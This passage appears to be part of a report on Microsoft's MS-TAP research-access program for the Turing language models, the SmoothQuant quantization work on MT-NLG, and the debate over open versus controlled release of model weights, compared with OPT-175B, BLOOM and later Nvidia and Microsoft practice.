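Academics who studied only open models at the time would miss some of the strongest systems. HELM could measure how much they would miss only because Microsoft and Anthropic had given its team access to their models.

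### SmoothQuant: changing the model itself

The MIT project produced *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way to run very large models on fewer GPUs by storing their numbers less precisely.

A model like MT-NLG normally uses 16 bits for each number. Cutting this to 8 bits halves the memory, and it can also speed up the arithmetic if the activations are in 8 bits too. Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. The simplest method of conversion is:

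stored value = x ÷ Δ, rounded to the nearest whole number, where Δ = largest absolute value ÷ 127

This works well for weights, which are fairly even in size, but badly for activations, because a few are around 100 times larger than the rest. If the largest activation is 100, Δ is about 0.79, and activations of 0.5 and 1 both become 1. On OPT-175B, simple 8-bit conversion reduced the average score on seven tests from 66.9% to 35.5%.

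The solution works because the very large activations always occur in the same few channels, or positions in the list of values. SmoothQuant divides each channel by a fixed number and multiplies the matching weights by the same number, so the two changes cancel out and the output stays the same. The number is usually the square root of the ratio between the channel's largest activation and its largest weight. If these are 100 and 1, the number is 10, and both maximums become 10. Both sets of values are then even enough to store in 8 bits.

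The researchers cut the number of GPUs used to run MT-NLG from 16 to 8, so the model fit on a single server. For a passage of 128 tokens, memory use fell from 1,040 to 527 gigabytes and processing time rose from 232 to 253 milliseconds. For longer passages, the times were almost equal. Average accuracy on four tests stayed at 73.1%, although the score on one of them, HellaSwag, fell by 1.7 points.

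For this work, the researchers had to record activations inside the model while it processed sample sentences, then change its weights and run the altered version. An ordinary API that returns only text or word probabilities allows none of these steps.

Xiao and colleagues thanked MS-TAP for its support, along with an Eric Lin, presumably the Microsoft employee of that name on the MIT project. They did not state who ran the MT-NLG experiments or on whose computers, so the paper doesn't establish that Microsoft gave MIT the weights. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Nvidia, which could have run the tests on its own copy.

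The team developed and compared its methods mainly on OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, whose weights were public, and only later used MT-NLG to show that the technique worked on a model three times as large. Other researchers can use the team's published code to check the method on the public models, but they cannot verify the MT-NLG figures.

### The program's end and Microsoft's later scheme

Microsoft published no end date for MS-TAP. It created the program's web page on 5 March 2021. A copy saved in April 2026 had no notice of closure, but one saved in August 2026 had a note that the program had "reached its conclusion". The timing of the note is not a reliable guide to when the work stopped, because Microsoft did not keep the page up to date. The April copy still described Phase 1 as current, although it also listed projects from Phase 2.

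Microsoft had meanwhile started a much larger program for academics. Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* describes it as a grant program that gives researchers access to AI models through Azure. It began with a small pilot, and its first open call drew nearly 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries. According to Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’*, the program started in April 2023 and grew to 200 projects in 15 countries. MS-TAP had 14 projects in three countries across its two phases.

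The newer scheme is a successor to MS-TAP mainly in purpose. Microsoft did not present it as a continuation, and highlighted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without mentioning the Turing family. The scheme's goals included research on the safety and evaluation of AI models, as MS-TAP's had, but also scientific discovery and uses of AI in society. At KAIST, a Korean university, 213 students used a GPT-4 chatbot to improve their English essays. Astronomers built another chatbot that drew on more than 300,000 papers.

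The newer scheme mainly removes a financial barrier, while MS-TAP also controlled who could use the model. Azure's OpenAI models are sold commercially, so a researcher who fails to win a grant may still be able to buy access to them. A team that Microsoft turned down for MS-TAP could not buy access to MT-NLG from Microsoft, and Nvidia's early-access service, once it opened, had its own selection process.

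MS-TAP may have allowed deeper research than the grants for OpenAI models on Azure. Grant holders can query those models and in some cases customize them, but they do not receive the weights. A project like SmoothQuant would still need an open-weight model or the model owner's help.

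## Arguments for open release and controlled access, tested on the Turing models

Microsoft never argued at length for keeping the Turing weights private, but its statements about MS-TAP imply that large language models can cause harm, that keeping their weights private reduces that harm, and that a few selected researchers can find the problems before a wider release.

### How much harm withholding the weights could prevent

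The developers' own bias tests show that MT-NLG could cause harm. But biased text does most of its damage when a company builds the model into a product, and a company that withholds the weights can still do that. Microsoft was using T-NLG in Bing within months of announcing it. Withholding the weights only prevents harm by others, such as a company that deploys the model carelessly or a propagandist who wants cheap articles.

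*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test of marginal risk for deliberate misuse, meaning the harm that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. In six steps, the analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

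Comparing language models with older tools can change how risky the models appear. In 2023, MIT researchers found that open models could supply information useful for making pandemic pathogens, and recommended against letting model weights spread. They did not compare the models' information with what was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues point out in a summary of their paper that RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison. Neither found that people with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than people with only the internet.

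If Microsoft had published MT-NLG's weights in October 2021, the marginal risk of propagandists using them to write fake news would probably have been low, though nobody seems to have measured it. Propagandists could already hire writers or download EleutherAI's GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Social media companies could remove fake accounts regardless of which model had written the posts. MT-NLG would probably have written better text than GPT-J, but it needed more than a dozen expensive GPUs. Most small groups could have afforded only a smaller model, and a government that could afford the GPUs could also have paid for writers.

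The benefit of publishing MT-NLG fell further within a year, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers and the BigScience project published BLOOM. HELM ranked MT-NLG above both for accuracy, so publishing it would still have had some benefit, but much less than in 2021.

Microsoft could not have known in October 2021 how soon these rivals would arrive. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, because a company cannot recall weights once it has published them. But it only justifies delaying release, not refusing it permanently. Microsoft could have reconsidered once BLOOM was out, and there is no public sign that it did.

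A low marginal risk is also not enough to show that a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits.

### Letting selected researchers go first

MS-TAP gives some support to the idea that a few researchers can find the problems first. HELM found that MT-NLG had trouble with typing errors and tended to rely on stereotypes. But the two papers Microsoft highlighted from Phase 1 did not test a Turing model.

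HELM also came late, two months after Nvidia announced its MT-NLG service in September 2022. Microsoft and Nvidia may have seen some of the results in advance, but customers who applied at the start had only the developers' own tests.

A small group will also miss some risks. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) argues that no single organization can foresee all the risks of a model this adaptable, and that researchers from many institutions, cultures, languages and disciplines should examine it. MS-TAP's 14 projects, in three countries, fell well short of that.

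### What open release would have added

The scientific case for open release is the easiest to make. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety need a model's weights, and that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments on them. This happened to MT-NLG when Nvidia closed its service in February 2025. Anyone can still read the replies that HELM collected, but the public can no longer send the model new prompts.

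According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *MAI (Microsoft)*, Microsoft shut down the hosted version of another of its models in February 2026, but the weights stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive MIT License. Researchers who had used the hosted version could keep using the model by running their own copy.

Researchers cannot answer every scientific question with a model's weights alone. Outsiders with MT-NLG's weights, for example, would still have needed its training data to trace a stereotype back to the documents it came from.

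Open release also lets more people influence how a model behaves. The developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas anyone with a model's weights can train it to behave differently. A hospital with the weights can also run the model without sending patients' records to another company. Kapoor and colleagues expect open release to increase competition among companies that build products on models, but not among those that supply the hardware. If MT-NLG's weights had been released, for example, most people who downloaded them would have needed GPUs from Nvidia, one of the model's two developers.

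The main objection to open release is that the developer permanently loses control of the model. It can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back, and users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The point about safeguards has little force for MT-NLG, because its developers trained it without any countermeasures against bias. The loss of control would still have mattered, because if someone had discovered a serious danger in 2023, Nvidia could have stopped serving the model, but neither Nvidia nor Microsoft could have deleted downloaded copies.

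### Who could have run the models

Another objection is that hardly anyone could have used the weights. Its strength depends on the memory each model needs:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes, as in the worked examples in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Stored this way, MT-NLG's weights require 14 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Microsoft and Nvidia used to train it.

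| Model | Parameters | Weights at 2 bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-NLG | 17 billion | 34 GB | 1 |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 350 GB | 5 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 352 GB | 5 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 1,060 GB | 14 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs working memory. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cites research in which serving many users at once, or processing very long inputs, raised total memory use to two or three times the size of the weights.

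MT-NLG needed less than that, because it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. For each token, a model of this design stores two lists of 20,480 numbers in each of its 105 layers. At 2 bytes per number, this comes to about 8.6 megabytes per token, or 17.6 gigabytes for a full-length passage. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, and two such servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Loading the weights would have left 220 gigabytes, enough for about 12 full-length passages at once.

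Two servers cost about $400,000 at Nvidia's 2021 prices, which was too much for most university groups, though not for national laboratories, large companies or groups that could share a cluster. A patient researcher could have managed without GPUs. Nvidia said in an announcement carried by AIwire that a response took over a minute on an ordinary CPU server, which is far too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for a small experiment.

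The objection is much weaker for T-NLG. At 34 gigabytes, the model would have fitted on two of the 32-gigabyte GPUs that Microsoft used to train it, and later on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Many laboratories could have run it in 2020, when it was the largest model of its kind.

High running costs also weaken both arguments. Only a few researchers could have run MT-NLG if it had been released openly, but most people who wanted to misuse it couldn't have run it either.

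### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta and BigScience each had a model about the size of GPT-3 in 2022, and each shared it more widely than Microsoft had shared MT-NLG.

Under the policy described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), anyone could download Meta's smaller OPT models, with up to 66 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a noncommercial licence. It also published its training code and a logbook of problems during training, including hardware failures that forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months.

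OPT-175B had much the same faults as MT-NLG. It produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and on CrowS-Pairs, a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, it scored 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2 (higher is more biased). Zhang and colleagues considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and MT-NLG's developers had reached a similar conclusion about their own model. Meta took this as a reason to let many more researchers study the problem. Its licence also addressed the risk more precisely than secrecy would have, because it prohibited the careless commercial use that worried both teams while allowing research.

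Meta's other reason was environmental. It estimated that training OPT-175B had released 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with published estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. If researchers can share one trained model, they don't need to train their own. Nvidia, however, offered MT-NLG untrained, so every customer who accepted would have had to repeat the training.

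BigScience, an international research collaboration, went further with BLOOM by offering the weights free to anyone, including companies, under a licence with 13 restrictions on use. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces the licence, which is dated 19 May 2022. The collaboration's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), explains that the restrictions also cover fine-tuned versions and other models trained on BLOOM's outputs. BigScience published 223 of the 498 components of its training data and held back the rest because of licensing, privacy or agreements with their owners. It invited researchers who needed the full collection to apply for access.

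Researchers soon used both BLOOM and OPT. BigScience compared BLOOM with OPT models of several sizes and found the largest versions about equal on a set of English tests, though BLOOM was ahead on four of them when given one solved example. HELM tested both models, and an MIT team developed its SmoothQuant method on them before trying it on MT-NLG. A group that wanted to include MT-NLG in such a comparison needed Microsoft or Nvidia to agree.

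Documented misuse of either model is hard to find. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a joint statement by experts with differing views on openness, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) said tentatively that they knew of no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model it clearly should not have. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because it is hard to monitor what people do with downloaded weights. Open models of other kinds have done harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images of real people.

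BLOOM's licence restrictions probably explain little of its clean record, because a malicious user can ignore them. Meta's vetting was not a reliable barrier either. The weights of a later Meta model, LLaMA, leaked in March 2023, which showed how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have them.

### A review board for research access

Microsoft, Meta and BigScience had each set their own rules for releasing models. Liang, Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues thought this was dangerous because one developer's careless release could harm everyone, even if the others were cautious. In their May 2022 article on community norms, they proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access to any participating company's models.

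The proposed process would begin with a call for proposals, a step taken from MS-TAP. In the call, a developer would list the models on offer and the research it considered most urgent. A researcher would reply with two or three pages on the project's aims, the type of access and computing power it required, and its ethical risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision, but outsiders could see when it had gone against the board's advice.

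Such a board would have fixed several of MS-TAP's problems. Microsoft did not say how it chose teams or how many it turned down. It also did not say what kind of access each team received, which every proposal to the board would have had to specify. Liang and colleagues named their selection criteria (scientific merit, importance and the handling of ethical risks) and wanted openness by default. They also wanted developers to tell researchers when they updated or withdrew a model, so HELM's team would not have had to assume that MT-NLG stayed the same throughout the study.

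The board would have left Microsoft in charge. The company could still have refused any proposal, or declined to offer MT-NLG at all, with bad publicity as the only penalty. The article also does not address whether a company may review papers before publication, which is the most worrying question about MS-TAP's terms. A later team that wanted to check someone else's result would have needed a new approval, and the model would have had to be still running.

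The article thanks Horvitz, who had helped present MS-TAP to the public, and others for their comments. Even so, no developer appears to have set up such a board.

### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia has since reversed its policy. In October 2026 it published the trained weights of two models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), along with training data and instructions for reproducing the training. The larger model, Super, has 120 billion parameters but uses 12 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster without reducing the memory it needs.

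Nvidia also supplies a compressed version of Super that stores most numbers in 4 bits. At that precision, its 120 billion parameters take about 60 gigabytes, and Nvidia ran the model on a single GPU. Across 36 tests, the compressed version typically kept more than 99% of the original's accuracy. The objection that hardly anyone can run a large open model is therefore much weaker. Even MT-NLG would fit on two of Nvidia's 192-gigabyte B200 GPUs if it could be compressed to 4 bits per parameter, or 265 gigabytes, without becoming much worse.

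Microsoft's practice is more mixed. It publishes the weights of its small Phi models. One of these, Phi-4, which it put on Hugging Face in January 2025, has 14 billion parameters, not many fewer than T-NLG. Microsoft has been more guarded with the larger MAI family from its Microsoft AI division. In August 2025, it did not publish the weights of MAI-1-preview or even its parameter count.

In 2026 Microsoft began to let customers change MAI models without publishing the models. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) announced that three outside hosting companies would offer the models and that developers could "tune the weights directly". In November Microsoft added a scheme called MAI Licensed Weights. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that the scheme lets a customer have a MAI model customized and run it in its own Azure account.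 The customer may not run the model anywhere else, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026).

Both companies have also signed an open letter in favour of open weights, together with Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and more than 20 others. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* attributes Microsoft's support to its cloud business, which can earn money by hosting other developers' models. This is plausible, and Nvidia has a similar interest in selling GPUs. A company that sells computing has always had less commercial reason to keep models secret than one that sells only models.

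The argument from harm, however, is stronger now than it was for the Turing models. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically. They knew of no attacker who had done this with one, and assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools. Models have improved greatly since then. Nemotron 3.5 Super solves 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises a model built for cybersecurity. A developer deciding whether to publish such a model today can't rely on the 2024 assessment, or on the apparently harmless record of OPT-175B and BLOOM. Bateman and colleagues allowed for this by supporting open release for most models but staged release or structured access for some future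 ones.

Microsoft's new licences also weaken the claim that only published weights allow deep research. If a company can let a customer adapt a model inside Azure, it could let a university team examine one there too, while keeping the power to withdraw it. Microsoft has so far aimed the scheme at businesses. A research version would still need public rules for choosing teams, a guarantee that they could publish unwelcome results, and a promise to keep the model available long enough for others to check those results.
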